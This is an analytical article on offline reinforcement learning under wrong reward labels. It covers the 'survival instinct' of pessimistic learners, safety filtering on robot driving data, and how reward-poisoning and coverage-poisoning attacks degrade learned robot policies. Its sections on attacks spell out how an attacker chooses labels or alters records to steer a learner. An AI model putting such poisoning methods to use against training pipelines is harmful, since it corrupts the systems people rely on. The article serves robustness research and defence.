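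For each task they recorded 110 runs, ten from Meta-World's scripted policy and 100 from the same policy with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5. They trained ten policies for each combination of algorithm and reward label, then tested each policy on 50 goals that were not in the data. The score is the share of goals reached. Because the goals are new, the score partly measures generalisation, which the theory does not cover.

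### How a reached goal becomes the longest run

In the original environment, every recording lasts 500 steps whether or not the arm succeeds, and Li and colleagues say that such data generally have no positive bias. They modified the environment to end the episode when the arm reaches the goal, and marked the last step as terminal. The learner therefore values what follows at 0, as if the arm rested at the goal forever. A failed run times out at 500 steps, and the data don't include what follows. Because a success is treated as continuing forever, it counts as longer than any failure, even if the arm reaches the goal in 100 steps.

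They also rescaled the true reward from [0, 10] to [−1, 0]. On the original scale, the arm could have kept collecting reward by hovering just short of the goal, while on the new scale it stops losing reward once it reaches the goal. The rescaling also made the wrong-reward test harder. The negated reward now lies between 0 and 1, so, like the random reward, it rewards the arm for time spent without reaching the goal. Negating the original reward would have penalised the arm at every step, and it could have escaped the penalties by reaching the goal.

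A calculation shows how pessimism can outweigh the reward for failing. Li and colleagues used a discount of 0.998 for these tasks, which puts the lower limit on values in ATAC and PSPI at −1,000. The table compares an arm that reaches the goal after 100 steps with one that wanders for 500. The last column assumes the learner assigns the lowest possible value to the state after the time-out.

| Reward per step | Goal after 100 steps | Wandering, recorded steps only | Wandering, then the unknown |
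|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero) | 0 | 0 | −368 |
| 0.5 (random, on average) | 45 | 158 | −209 |
| 1 (the highest negated reward) | 91 | 316 | −51 |

On the recorded steps alone, wandering receives more than three times as much reward as success in the last two rows. When the unknown state is included, success is better in every row. A success that receives no reward along the way is still worth 0, while the failure with the highest recorded reward is worth −51.

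The result depends on the discount factor. At 0.99, the value used for the walking robots, the lower limit is −200, and a penalty 500 steps away shrinks to about 1.3 at the start. Wandering under the random reward would then be worth about 48, more than the roughly 32 for success. Li and colleagues likewise say that the algorithms must plan over a long horizon for the pessimism to affect the earlier steps of a failed run.

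The calculation also assumes that the arm cannot wander forever. Unless its observations include a clock, a policy might loop through positions from the middle of failed recordings and never reach a state without data. Under the random reward, such a loop would have a value of 250. The learner can therefore succeed only if the data contain no such loop or if it fails to find one.

### Results on the 15 tasks

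The table gives ATAC's success rates on nine of the tasks and its average over all 15.

| Task | Behaviour cloning | True | Zero | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| peg-insert-side | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| reach | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| push | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| pick-place | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| hand-insert | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| door-lock | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
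| drawer-open | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| box-close | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| window-open | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| average of all 15 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The clearest success was on peg-insert-side, where ATAC with negated rewards beat behaviour cloning by 34 points. PSPI did about as well there, scoring 0.91. On reach, both algorithms did much better than behaviour cloning with every wrong reward.

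On hand-insert, ATAC's success rate fell from 0.80 with the true rewards to 0.36 with zero rewards, slightly below cloning. The data alone can't explain this drop, because PSPI scored 0.81 on the same data with either true or negated rewards. The failure was more consistent on pick-place, where negated rewards lowered ATAC's success rate from 0.38 to 0.24 and PSPI's from 0.47 to 0.14, about the level of cloning.

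Averaged over the tasks, ATAC scored almost the same with true, zero and negated rewards. However, its average with the true rewards was less than three points above cloning, so correct rewards helped little on these data and wrong ones could not do much harm on average. On four of the tasks, cloning already succeeded at least 98% of the time, which left little room for a reward to help.

ATAC and PSPI did worse than behaviour cloning on drawer-open, bin-picking and box-close, even with the true rewards. Li and colleagues suggest that overfitting or optimisation errors may have caused this. ATAC's average scores on box-close and window-open also have standard errors of up to 0.13, so its apparent gains from wrong rewards on those tasks may partly reflect unstable training with the true rewards.

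The other algorithms varied more. IQL's score on peg-insert-side fell from 0.60 with the true rewards to 0.34 with random ones and 0.11 with negated ones. CQL scored 0.82 on door-open with the true rewards and no more than 0.12 with any wrong reward. The decision transformer's scores again barely depended on the labels, and it opened the drawer every time under all four reward labels.

### The termination flag is also a label

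Li and colleagues replaced the rewards, but their data still record which runs reached the goal and when. Anyone repeating this with a real robot would need a success detector, which is already a simple reward. The experiment removes only the graded reward, which Meta-World's designers wrote by hand to encourage progress such as grasping the object.

For the walking robots, Li and colleagues made the opposite change and deleted the terminal steps, because those episodes ended in falls. The person preparing the data therefore has to know which endings are good, even if every reward is wrong.

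They tested the effect of that deletion separately, but did not train any Meta-World policies without the added flag. Their theory predicts that the flag matters, but it's unclear how much of the robustness depends on it.

### Training on data without unsafe steps

The theory also implies that a pessimistic learner trained only on safe data should stay safe. Li and colleagues tested this on 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, in which a simulated point robot or car presses buttons, drives in circles, reaches goals or pushes an object. The data come from *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023). Each recorded step has a reward and a cost, and the cost is above zero when the agent breaks a safety rule. The aim is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping an episode's total cost within a limit. Liu and colleagues recorded expert policies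 they had trained under different limits, so the data include both safe and unsafe behaviour.

Li and colleagues deleted every step with a non-zero cost and trained ordinary ATAC and PSPI on the rest. Suppose a recorded car drives safely for 50 steps, spends five steps in a hazard and then drives on. The filter splits the recording into two pieces, and the first ends at the edge of the hazard. Behaviour cloning would still copy the approach to the hazard. A pessimistic learner should turn away earlier, because the data don't show what happens beyond the edge.

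The experiment used the true rewards throughout, so it gives no evidence about zero, random or negated ones. But the reward in these tasks is separate from the cost, so a policy that maximised reward alone could drive through a hazard. The experiment therefore tests whether pessimism and filtered data can prevent this without a cost signal during training.

The table gives results for nine of the 16 tasks. A cost of 1 or less is within the limit, and higher rewards are better. The specialised algorithm shown for each task is the best of those Liu and colleagues tested, excluding behaviour cloning.

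| Task | ATAC reward | ATAC cost | PSPI cost | Specialised reward | Specialised cost | Specialised algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointButton1 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 1.04 | 0.13 | 1.35 | COptiDICE |
| PointCircle1 | 0.40 | 2.79 | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.69 | CDT |
| PointGoal1 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.98 | BCQ-Lag |
| PointGoal2 | 0.55 | 2.30 | 2.55 | 0.40 | 1.31 | CPQ |
| PointPush1 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.86 | BCQ-Lag |
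| CarButton1 | −0.06 | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.21 | 1.60 | CDT |
| CarCircle1 | 0.66 | 5.51 | 5.92 | 0.60 | 1.73 | CDT |
| CarGoal1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.78 | BCQ-Lag |
| CarPush2 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 1.07 | COptiDICE |

The specialised algorithms train on the full data and use the cost labels in different ways. CPQ learns a separate estimate of future cost and uses it to screen actions. COptiDICE limits the cost while choosing how often the policy should visit each state and action. CDT is a decision transformer that takes a target cost as well as a target return. BCQ-Lag adds an adjustable cost penalty to BCQ.

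Over all 16 tasks, ATAC stayed within the limit on nine, PSPI on six and the best specialised algorithm on seven. This supports the claim on Li and colleagues' web page that training on the safe portion works about as well as the specialised methods, at least for meeting the limit. On the six tasks where both ATAC and the specialised algorithm met the limit, ATAC earned about the same reward with the car but clearly less with the point robot. The filter may explain the lower reward, because deleting every costly step amounts to setting the cost limit to zero, while a specialised algorithm can incur costs up to the actual limit.

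A policy can meet the cost limit and still visit unsafe states many times per episode. Liu and colleagues average their results over limits of 20, 40 and 80, and Li and colleagues use an equivalent single limit of 34.29. ATAC's lowest score, 0.51 on PointPush1, therefore corresponds to a cost of about 17 per episode. The filter had deleted every step with a cost, so even this policy often left the filtered data. At these settings, the survival instinct was too weak to produce the near-total avoidance that the theory predicts for a sufficiently pessimistic learner with enough data.

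ATAC and PSPI exceeded the limit on all four circle tasks, and ATAC's cost on the harder car version was almost six times the limit. Li and colleagues suggest that a safe policy is hard to learn from the circle data, since other algorithms also do poorly on it. That may be true for the car, but CDT met the limit on PointCircle1 and exceeded it by only 5% on PointCircle2. The full data with cost labels seem to contain useful information that the filtered data lack or that ATAC and PSPI could not use.

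Li and colleagues also compared their results only with algorithms that don't use behaviour cloning, although the benchmark includes BC-Safe, which applies cloning to safe recordings. Without a behaviour-cloning policy trained on the same filtered steps, it's hard to tell how much of the low cost comes from the survival instinct and how much from copying safe driving.

The count of nine could also change. Li and colleagues chose the level of pessimism for each task by the measured reward and cost, then reported results from the same three training runs they had used to choose it. ATAC's costs on the two car goal tasks were 0.99 and 1.00, so new runs could easily put either one over the limit. Li and colleagues describe the safety results as preliminary.

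### Later work on filtering

Later methods often filter whole runs instead of single steps. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deletes every run whose total cost exceeds the limit, then raises the cost labels of the remaining runs to match the limit, so that a policy conditioned on that limit can learn from all of them. This kind of filter keeps unsafe steps in runs whose total cost is within the limit, so a policy that stays close to the remaining data can satisfy the limit and still enter unsafe states.

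*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) is closer to the experiment by Li and colleagues, since it trains a policy only on transitions that avoid unsafe states. The method first fits a behaviour policy to the safe data. The paper warns that this fitted policy is not strictly safe to run, because it may give some probability to states outside the data, so the method uses it only to constrain the policy being trained. ATAC's costs after filtering also suggest that removing unsafe examples does not by itself stop a neural network from choosing unsafe actions.

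Another approach is to check actions while the policy is running. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses separately learned safety estimates to certify the actions a policy proposes. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the dataset to compute a shield, which rules out actions that would lead to unsafe states. The method assumes that the designer already knows which states are safe. Neither method relies on pessimism alone to keep the policy safe.

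*Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) argues for keeping the unsafe data. It separates collisions from successful runs and uses the collisions to teach the learner which regions are dangerous. It warns that treating the two kinds of data alike can make a policy either too cautious or biased towards unsafe behaviour. Filtering also treats them differently, but it discards the information in the collisions. A learner trained on filtered data can't distinguish places where collisions occurred from harmless places that nobody recorded, so it has to avoid both.

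*Learning Conservative Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data* (2025) makes a similar choice for safety filters, which override a controller's unsafe actions. It describes an earlier method that trains only on safe trajectories and treats any state unlike the data as unsafe, which is an explicit version of the survival instinct. The newer method trains on both safe and unsafe demonstrations and adds a loss term inspired by CQL to stay conservative in unfamiliar states as well. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) also defines its offline problem with both safe and unsafe trajectories.

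Filtering also requires someone to label the unsafe steps first. *SafeMIL* (2025) and *OSIL* (2026) reduce this work by learning what to avoid from a few examples of undesirable trajectories and a large mixed set. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) uses preference data instead of full cost labels to select safe data. When it can't certify a selection, it returns a conservative one and reports that it has no certificate.

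Wrong cost labels would be especially harmful to a filter, because an unsafe step labelled as safe stays in the data, and the survival instinct then permits it. Liu and colleagues provide a tool that creates such errors for testing. It relabels some high-cost trajectories as low-cost and raises their rewards, so dangerous behaviour looks both safe and well rewarded.

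## What the finding means for reward poisoning

Reward poisoning is the deliberate alteration of rewards in training data to change the learned policy. It is a realistic threat wherever outsiders supply the rewards, for example when a company buys user ratings from a contractor. The relabelling experiments, in which ATAC learned to hop from negated rewards, show only that three simple wrong rewards do little harm on some datasets. They do not establish that pessimistic algorithms can withstand poisoning, because an attacker can study a dataset and choose rewards to suit it, which may do far more harm. An attacker who can also change the recorded states and actions can undermine the protection, because the survival instinct depends on which behaviour the data contain.

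### The worst labels an attacker can choose

Suppose a learner is pessimistic enough to solve the constrained problem from the theory exactly. It then picks the surviving policy with the highest return under the labels. The attacker controls the labels but not the set $S$ of surviving policies, so poisoning can lower the true return by at most

$$\max_{\pi\in S}J_r(\pi)-\min_{\pi\in S}J_r(\pi).$$

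The harm that poisoned rewards can do depends on how much true returns vary among the policies that pessimism doesn't rule out. If they vary little, no reward labels can do much harm, but if they vary a lot, an attacker only has to make the worst of these policies look like the best.

In the robot example with two actions, walking forever is the only surviving policy, so the spread is zero. With labels between −1 and 1, lunging is worth at most $1-18=-17$ and walking at least −10, so no relabelling within that range makes the robot lunge. To make it lunge, the attacker would have to label lunging above 8 even with walking labelled −1, and a simple check on the range of the rewards would catch that.

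Once the data also include standing, the spread is 10. The true labels are 1 for walking and 0 for standing, so changes that total just over 1 per step can reverse their order. If the attacker labels walking 0.49 and standing 0.51, the learner values them at 4.9 and 5.1 and stands forever. Its true return falls from 10 to 0, although both false labels look like ordinary rewards.

Negating every reward has the same effect but requires larger changes. Suppose 40% of the records show walking, 30% standing and 30% lunging. Negation changes each walking reward by 2, for a total change of 80 per 100 records. The attacker could instead raise each standing reward to 1 and lower each walking reward to 0.99, for a total change of 30.4.

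Negating the rewards requires an attacker to change them a lot, but no other labels do more harm to this ideal learner, because the policy with the highest negated return has the lowest true return. Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024), in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this for learners that come within $\delta$ of the best policy the data support. If every reward's sign is flipped, such a learner ends up within $\delta$ of the worst policy the data support.

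Real learners have limited pessimism, and for them negation may not be the worst case, so a test that uses only negated rewards can miss a weakness. In the two-action robot example, if the learner values unseen states at −11.5 instead of −20, then under negated rewards walking is worth −10 and lunging −10.35, so the robot walks. If the attacker also labels each lunge +1, the value of lunging rises to −9.35 and the robot lunges.

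Negating the rewards did not always do the most harm in the experiments. On the hand-insert task, ATAC performed worse with zero rewards than with negated ones, even though the zero rewards were not designed to do damage.

Li and colleagues' definition of positive data bias already allows for an attacker, because it takes the worst case over a class of reward labels. A good score with one label, such as zero, doesn't show that the tied policies perform similarly, because the algorithm may have settled on one of the better ones.

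### Attacks on data that cover every action

In the early attack studies, a learner could follow any policy and still stay within the support of the data. In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019) considered an attacker who knows the dataset and the learning algorithm but can change only the rewards. The attacker picks a target policy and looks for the smallest changes that make the learner adopt it.

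The attacks targeted two learners, neither of which is pessimistic. One averages the recorded rewards and transitions in a small problem, then acts as if the averages were exact. The other controls a simulated vehicle by fitting a linear model of its motion and a quadratic model of its costs. The table compares the size of the reward changes with the size of the original rewards, both measured as the square root of the sum of squares.

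| Task | Attacker's goal | Changes | Original rewards | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grid world | a different path to the goal | 2.64 | 21.61 | 12% |
| grid world with two goals | the more distant goal | 0.38 | 11.09 | 3% |
| vehicle | a different destination | 0.73 | 112.94 | 0.6% |

All three attacks succeeded. In the small problems, Ma and colleagues prove that an attacker can make the learner adopt any target policy by changing rewards alone. They also prove that the largest change needed to any single reward label lies between $\tfrac12(1-\gamma)\Delta$ and $\tfrac12(1+\gamma)\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a small safety margin plus the most the learner would lose by taking the target action once and then behaving optimally.

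The robot that can walk or stand shows why poisoning can require only small changes to the rewards. Standing for one step and then walking forever is worth 9, compared with 10 for walking throughout, so $\Delta$ is just over 1. At a discount of 0.9, the bounds are about 0.05 and 0.95, and the labels of 0.49 and 0.51 change each true label by about 0.5. The attacker only has to overcome the one-step difference, even though the robot loses 10 over the long run.

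These data had no positive bias that could have protected a learner. The grid-world data contain every state-action pair exactly once, so every policy stays within the data, including the worst one. A penalty for rarely recorded actions wouldn't help, because it would be the same for every pair. The vehicle's data came from random control signals, and its fitted model gives a prediction for every state and action, so nothing keeps the controller near the data.

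*Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan et al., 2022) shows that pessimism about noisy estimates doesn't solve the problem of reward poisoning. Several agents learn from a shared dataset, and the attacker can change every agent's rewards. The attacker doesn't know which algorithms the agents use, but assumes that no agent takes an action if another action is better for it regardless of what the other agents do.

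The attack makes each agent's target action better by a fixed margin in every game that is statistically consistent with the data. Learners therefore choose the target action whether they use low (pessimistic) or high (optimistic) estimates. Wu and colleagues prove that this is possible if every combination of state and joint action appears often enough in the data. The number of records required grows with the square of the episode length. More data on every action helps the attacker here because it leaves less uncertainty about what the learners will conclude.

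An attack's size is the total absolute change it makes to the rewards, and linear programming can find the smallest attack that works. The required change depends on the dataset. It is zero if the target is already every agent's best choice, but in the worst cases it grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions, and the attacker may have to change the rewards for all of them.

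Wu and colleagues also prove that if even one combination is missing from the data, the attack can't be guaranteed to work on every possible learner. The data then can't rule out a high value for the missing action, so some learner might choose it. But pessimistic learners can still be vulnerable. The robot data contain no records after a fall, yet an attacker can make the pessimistic learner stand instead of walk.

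### Attacks on the walking-robot data

Xu and colleagues tested poisoning on D4RL data, some of which has a positive bias. Their attacker has the full dataset but doesn't know which algorithm the victim will use. Their policy contrast attack finds good and bad policies that the data support, then raises the rewards for the bad ones and lowers them for the good ones.

The total change to the rewards could be no larger than that from flipping the sign of a random 30% of them, and no single reward could change by more than twice the largest absolute reward in the data. The algorithms attacked were CQL, IQL and TD3-BC, the last of which penalises departures from the recorded actions. The normalised scores below are averages over five runs.

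| Dataset | Victim | True rewards | Random 30% flipped | Policy contrast | All flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| walker2d-medium | CQL | 81.8 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 67.7 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | TD3-BC | 91.0 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 13.1 |
| hopper-medium-expert | TD3-BC | 105.9 | 99.8 | 82.1 | 16.9 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | IQL | 44.3 | 43.5 | 37.8 | 1.1 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | IQL | 80.2 | 78.7 | 31.9 | −0.2 |
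| hopper-medium-replay | CQL | 85.2 | 25.1 | 30.3 | 0.7 |

A learner can tolerate many random reward errors and still fail when an attacker chooses the errors. On average, the policy contrast attack lowered the score by 26 points, while random flips lowered it by 12. The difference was clearest for an older attack that Xu and colleagues adapted from online learning. With the same budget on halfcheetah-medium-replay, it reduced IQL's score from 44.3 to 1.7, while random flips barely changed the score.

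Choosing which labels to flip didn't always do more harm than flipping them at random. On hopper-medium-replay, random flips did slightly more harm than the policy contrast attack. On all six datasets, flipping every reward did more harm than any limited attack, which is consistent with the result that full negation is the worst case for the ideal learner.

Flipping every reward reduced performance least on walker2d-medium, which has a strong length bias. The policy contrast attack reduced it most on the walker2d and hopper medium-replay data, which contain many ways to stay upright. This fits the argument about the spread, but the comparison is weak because each dataset had only one victim in this test. CQL's score of 67.7 with all rewards flipped is also close to the 68.1 that behaviour cloning scored on walker2d-medium in Li and colleagues' experiments, so imitation may explain CQL's robustness.

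On hopper-medium-expert, Xu and colleagues applied the same poisoned labels to four algorithms and harmed all of them. AWAC, a weighted form of imitation like AWR, was harmed much less than the other three. Limiting each change to half the original size didn't weaken the attack on the two datasets they tried. The smaller limit spread the changes over more records, so checking for extreme rewards may not be enough to stop the attack.

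### What a test with negated rewards leaves out

On hopper-medium-expert, TD3-BC scored 16.9 with all rewards flipped in one study, while ATAC scored 90.4 with negated rewards in the other. The algorithms differ, but the falls recorded in the data may also matter. Li and colleagues deleted them before training on wrong rewards, whereas the attack by Xu and colleagues changes only the rewards, so it would leave the falls in the data.

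A real attacker has no reason to delete the falls from the data. If they remain, negated rewards can favour falling immediately, as in the robot example. A victim who wants the protection ATAC had would have to identify and remove the bad endings before training.

The victim also has to choose a level of pessimism without knowing that the rewards are false and without the true scores that Li and colleagues used for tuning, so they might choose much less pessimism than ATAC needed.

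A good score with random or negated rewards is therefore not evidence that a learner can resist poisoning. Random errors are not targeted at the learner's weak points. Negated rewards are the worst case only for an ideal learner, and the published tests used edited data and a favourable setting. A more relevant test would use the victim's actual data and settings, with reward labels chosen for that dataset.

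### How much harm a few false labels can do

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves that if an attacker can replace a share $\epsilon$ of the records, no offline algorithm can guarantee a loss smaller than the order of $dH\epsilon$ in problems whose rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features. Here $H$ is the episode length. The limit holds even if the attacker changes only rewards.

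The argument is simplest when the number of state-action pairs is finite, and $d$ is that number. Suppose there are 100 pairs, episodes last 20 steps and the attacker controls 0.1% of the records. The pair with the fewest records makes up at most 1% of the data, so the attacker can corrupt at least a tenth of its records. Adding 1 to the reward in a tenth of its records raises the pair's average reward by 0.1.

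Suppose a second pair appears to earn 0.05 less than the possibly inflated one. The first pair is better by 0.05 if the data are clean, but worse by 0.05 if they are corrupt. The records are the same in both cases, so whichever pair the learner chooses, it loses 0.05 per step in one of them, or 1 over a whole episode. If the attacker controls 1% of the records, the loss rises to 10 out of a possible 20.

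More data doesn't reduce this loss if the corrupted share stays the same. Collecting the data more carefully doesn't remove it either, since some pair is always the least recorded. The proof describes the worst possible task, so it doesn't contradict ATAC's success on hopper data. Both pairs in the argument appear in the data, so staying within the data doesn't help the learner choose between them.

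Zhang and colleagues also give algorithms that come close to this limit. An algorithm needs no pessimism if the data cover every direction in feature space. Without that coverage, it needs a penalty that depends on $\epsilon$, and the paper proves that no algorithm can adapt to an unknown $\epsilon$ in general. This is a serious restriction in practice, because the victim of an attack rarely knows how many records are false.

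*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye and Yang, 2023) extends this approach to more flexible models. Its algorithm gives less weight to uncertain records and needs data that cover one good policy. It also requires the total amount of corruption, $\zeta$, as an input. In the linear case, the extra loss is proportional to $\zeta d/n$ for $n$ episodes, which matches the known lower bound.

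This bound is useful only when the corruption is small. If someone negates every reward, $\zeta$ grows in proportion to $n$ and the extra loss doesn't shrink with more data. Theorem 2 allows every label to be wrong but requires a positive data bias. Neither result protects against a large, targeted attack on data with many surviving policies, such as the medium-replay datasets.

### Attacks on the coverage of the data

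Theorem 2 assumes that the recorded states and actions come from the real environment. An attacker who can change them can also change which policies appear to survive.

One way to harm the learner without changing any rewards is to remove good behaviour from the data. Suppose every walking record is removed from the two-action robot data, and the learner values unrecorded actions at −20. It then values walking at −20 and lunging at −18 under the true rewards, so the robot lunges, even though all the labels are correct and walking is the only good policy.

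Another way is to make bad behaviour look safe, for example by altering the records to show the robot upright after each lunge. With the true rewards, the learner still walks, because it values walking throughout at 10 and one lunge followed by walking at 9. But lunging now appears to stay within the data, and label changes that total just over 1 per step would make the learner prefer it. With the original records, no labels between −1 and 1 could have done this.

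*Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack that aims to reduce coverage without changing the rewards. The attacker, who supplies or processes part of the data, looks for short sequences of behaviour that rarely occur in the data and slightly alters their states and actions so that they resemble common ones. In the main tests, the attacker altered 1% of the data by no more than 5%.

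The attack cut the returns of CQL, BEAR, BCQ and behaviour cloning by 83% on average across the three walking robots and a simulated driving task called Carla. The cut rose to 90% when the attacker first trained a model on the clean data and used its internal features to group similar behaviour. The table gives average returns for two of these algorithms under the simpler version of the attack.

| Task | CQL, clean | CQL, poisoned | Cloning, clean | Cloning, poisoned |
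|---|---|---|---|---|
| walker2d | 3132 | 438 | 744 | 107 |
| hopper | 3158 | 380 | 3450 | 384 |
| halfcheetah | 4822 | 626 | 4017 | 516 |
| Carla | 191 | 61 | 384 | 128 |

The attack cut CQL's return by 70% even when the attacker had access to only a random 1% of the walker2d data. An anomaly detector that Zhou and colleagues tried was about equally poor at identifying poisoned records and clean ones.

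Most D4RL datasets for hopper and walker2d have a length bias, and the rewards in these tests were correct, so both of the theory's conditions for "double robustness" may have held in the clean data. The returns still collapsed. The guarantee doesn't apply once someone has altered the transitions.

Zhou and colleagues explain the damage with the coverage ratio from the theory, which compares how often a policy visits a state-action pair with how often the data contain it. If this ratio is at most $C$ at every step, the ratio for a sequence of $l$ steps can be as high as $C^l$. With $C=2$, it could reach 32 over five steps. Their upper bound on the error in the estimated values grows by the same factor, so gaps in the coverage of whole sequences could matter much more than gaps at single steps, though the actual errors may grow more slowly than the bound.

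The experiments only partly support the explanation. Deleting the rare sequences did less harm than altering them, so lost coverage can't be the only cause. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the false records also distort the common behaviour.

Behaviour cloning lost about as much performance as CQL, although it has no value estimates and no pessimism. The attack therefore damages something that imitation also relies on, and the results don't show how much of CQL's loss came from a weaker survival instinct. Measuring how often the poisoned policies go outside the clean data would help separate the two effects.

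### Why new labels may not correct a harmful bias

The limit on what an attacker can do by changing the reward labels also applies to the user. If the survival instinct favours bad behaviour, the user may be unable to correct it by improving the rewards. Li and colleagues warn about data that creates this problem, and a variant of the robot example shows how it arises.

Suppose the robot can walk or stand, but every walking record ends after one step because the robot leaves the camera's view. Standing can continue forever within the data. With the true rewards, standing is worth 0 and walking is worth $1-18=-17$, so the learner stands. The user can lower the label for standing to −1, but standing is then worth −10, still more than walking. The attacker could not make the robot lunge because of these same two values.

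A label above 18 for walking would reverse the choice, but only by rewarding the robot for entering an unseen state. The learner has no data to show whether that state is the next step of a good walk or the start of a fall. Reducing the pessimism could also make the robot walk, but with correct labels the learner would have to value unseen states above about −1.1, which would leave little protection against wrong labels.

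Changing the data works better. The user could record longer walks, so walking no longer leads out of the data. If the recordings end because the robot has succeeded, the user could mark the last step as terminal, as Li and colleagues did for the robot arm. The learner would then value everything after that step at 0, so walking would be worth 1 and standing 0.

Reward labels help when good and bad policies both survive, as with long recordings of both walking and standing. But an attacker can then use the labels too, and the user has to change them by about as much as the attacker did to undo the attack.

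A user who suspects poisoning could replace every reward label with zero. This removes the attacker's influence over the rewards, but also the information that separates good surviving policies from bad ones. If the data contain both walking and standing, the learner would still need some trustworthy labels to choose between them.

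## What wrong-reward tests say about benchmark scores

Wrong rewards are also a useful experimental control when nobody has tampered with the data. An algorithm can score highly on a benchmark because it is good at maximising return, because it imitates good recorded behaviour, or because it survives on data where survival is enough. Researchers usually take a high score as evidence of the first. Retraining the algorithm on the same data with wrong rewards helps to separate these explanations.

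On hopper-medium, ATAC scored far higher than behaviour cloning with the original rewards and higher still with zero rewards, so its large lead there is weak evidence that it used the rewards to improve on the data. Its lead on halfcheetah-medium is much smaller but nearly disappears with zero rewards, which makes it better evidence of return maximisation.

Li and colleagues warn that biased data can give some algorithms a hidden advantage in comparisons like these. They recommend training every algorithm on wrong rewards as well as the true ones, and propose a number that summarises the result.

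### The bias score

The score estimates how strongly a dataset favours good behaviour whatever the reward:

$$\text{estimated positive bias}=\frac{\hat J^*}{\max\{\hat J^*-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{rand}},J_{\text{neg}}),\,0\}}.$$

Here $\hat J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return, and the other three terms are the true returns of policies trained on zero, random and negated rewards. The denominator is the gap between $\hat J^*$ and the lowest of these three returns, which estimates $\epsilon$ in the definition of positive data bias. A score of 10 means that the worst policy's return fell short of the estimated optimum by a tenth. The score is 1 if the worst policy has zero return, and infinite if it matches the estimated optimum.

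This illustration assumes an optimum of 100 on the normalised scale. ATAC's worst result on hopper-medium is 91.5, so the score is 100/(100 − 91.5), or about 11.8. Its worst result on halfcheetah-medium-expert is 41.0, so the score is 100/(100 − 41.0), or about 1.7. On hopper-expert and walker2d-expert, every wrong reward gives a result above 100, so both scores are infinite, as they are in Li and colleagues' published estimates.

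Large scores depend heavily on the estimate of the optimum. If the optimum is 111.1, which ATAC reached on hopper-expert with the true rewards, the score for hopper-medium drops from 11.8 to 5.7. Changing the estimate hardly matters for halfcheetah-medium-expert, where an optimum of 94.0 gives a score of 1.8 instead of 1.7. The loss is easier to compare between datasets than the score, which is its reciprocal.

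### Why a low score does not mean that the reward matters

The loss in the denominator has two parts:

$$\hat J^*-J_{\text{worst}}=(\hat J^*-J_{\text{true}})+(J_{\text{true}}-J_{\text{worst}}).$$

The first bracket is the gap between the optimum and the algorithm's score with the true rewards. The second is the further drop in score when the worst of the wrong rewards replaces them. The table splits ATAC's losses this way, again with an optimum of 100.

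| Dataset | Shortfall with true rewards | Further loss with the worst wrong reward | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 15.2 | −6.7 | 11.8 |
| hopper-random | 94.4 | −12.8 | 1.2 |
| halfcheetah-random | 97.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 48.8 | 9.8 | 1.7 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 8.5 | 50.5 | 1.7 |
| hopper-medium-replay | −1.5 | 53.4 | 1.9 |

Halfcheetah-medium and halfcheetah-medium-expert have the same bias score for opposite reasons. On the medium-expert data, ATAC does well with the true rewards and badly with the wrong ones. On the medium data, it does only moderately well with any reward, and it scores just 8 points higher with the true rewards than with zero rewards. On hopper-random, the bias score is close to its minimum even though ATAC does better with every wrong reward than with the true one.

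The bias score measures how close a learner with a wrong reward gets to the best possible return. If the data don't contain behaviour that good, the score will be low however little the reward matters.

The degradation percentage that Shin and colleagues used in their zero-reward tests is a better measure of whether the reward matters, because it measures the drop from the return with the true rewards instead of from the optimum. It has the opposite weakness, though, since it can be large when the algorithm learns almost nothing. On halfcheetah-random, AWR's return was 11.0 with the true rewards and −48.3 with zeros, which is a degradation of 20% but a difference of less than half a point on the normalised scale.

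### Different algorithms, different scores

In practice, estimates of positive data bias depend a great deal on which algorithm produced them. They should not, because the bias is a property of the data and the class of wrong rewards. The table gives the bias scores of two walker2d datasets, calculated from each algorithm's results. Behaviour cloning doesn't use rewards, so its ordinary score is used for all three wrong-reward results.

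| Algorithm | walker2d-medium | walker2d-medium-expert |
|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| PSPI | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| IQL | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| CQL | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| decision transformer | 4.1 | infinite |
| behaviour cloning | 3.1 | infinite |

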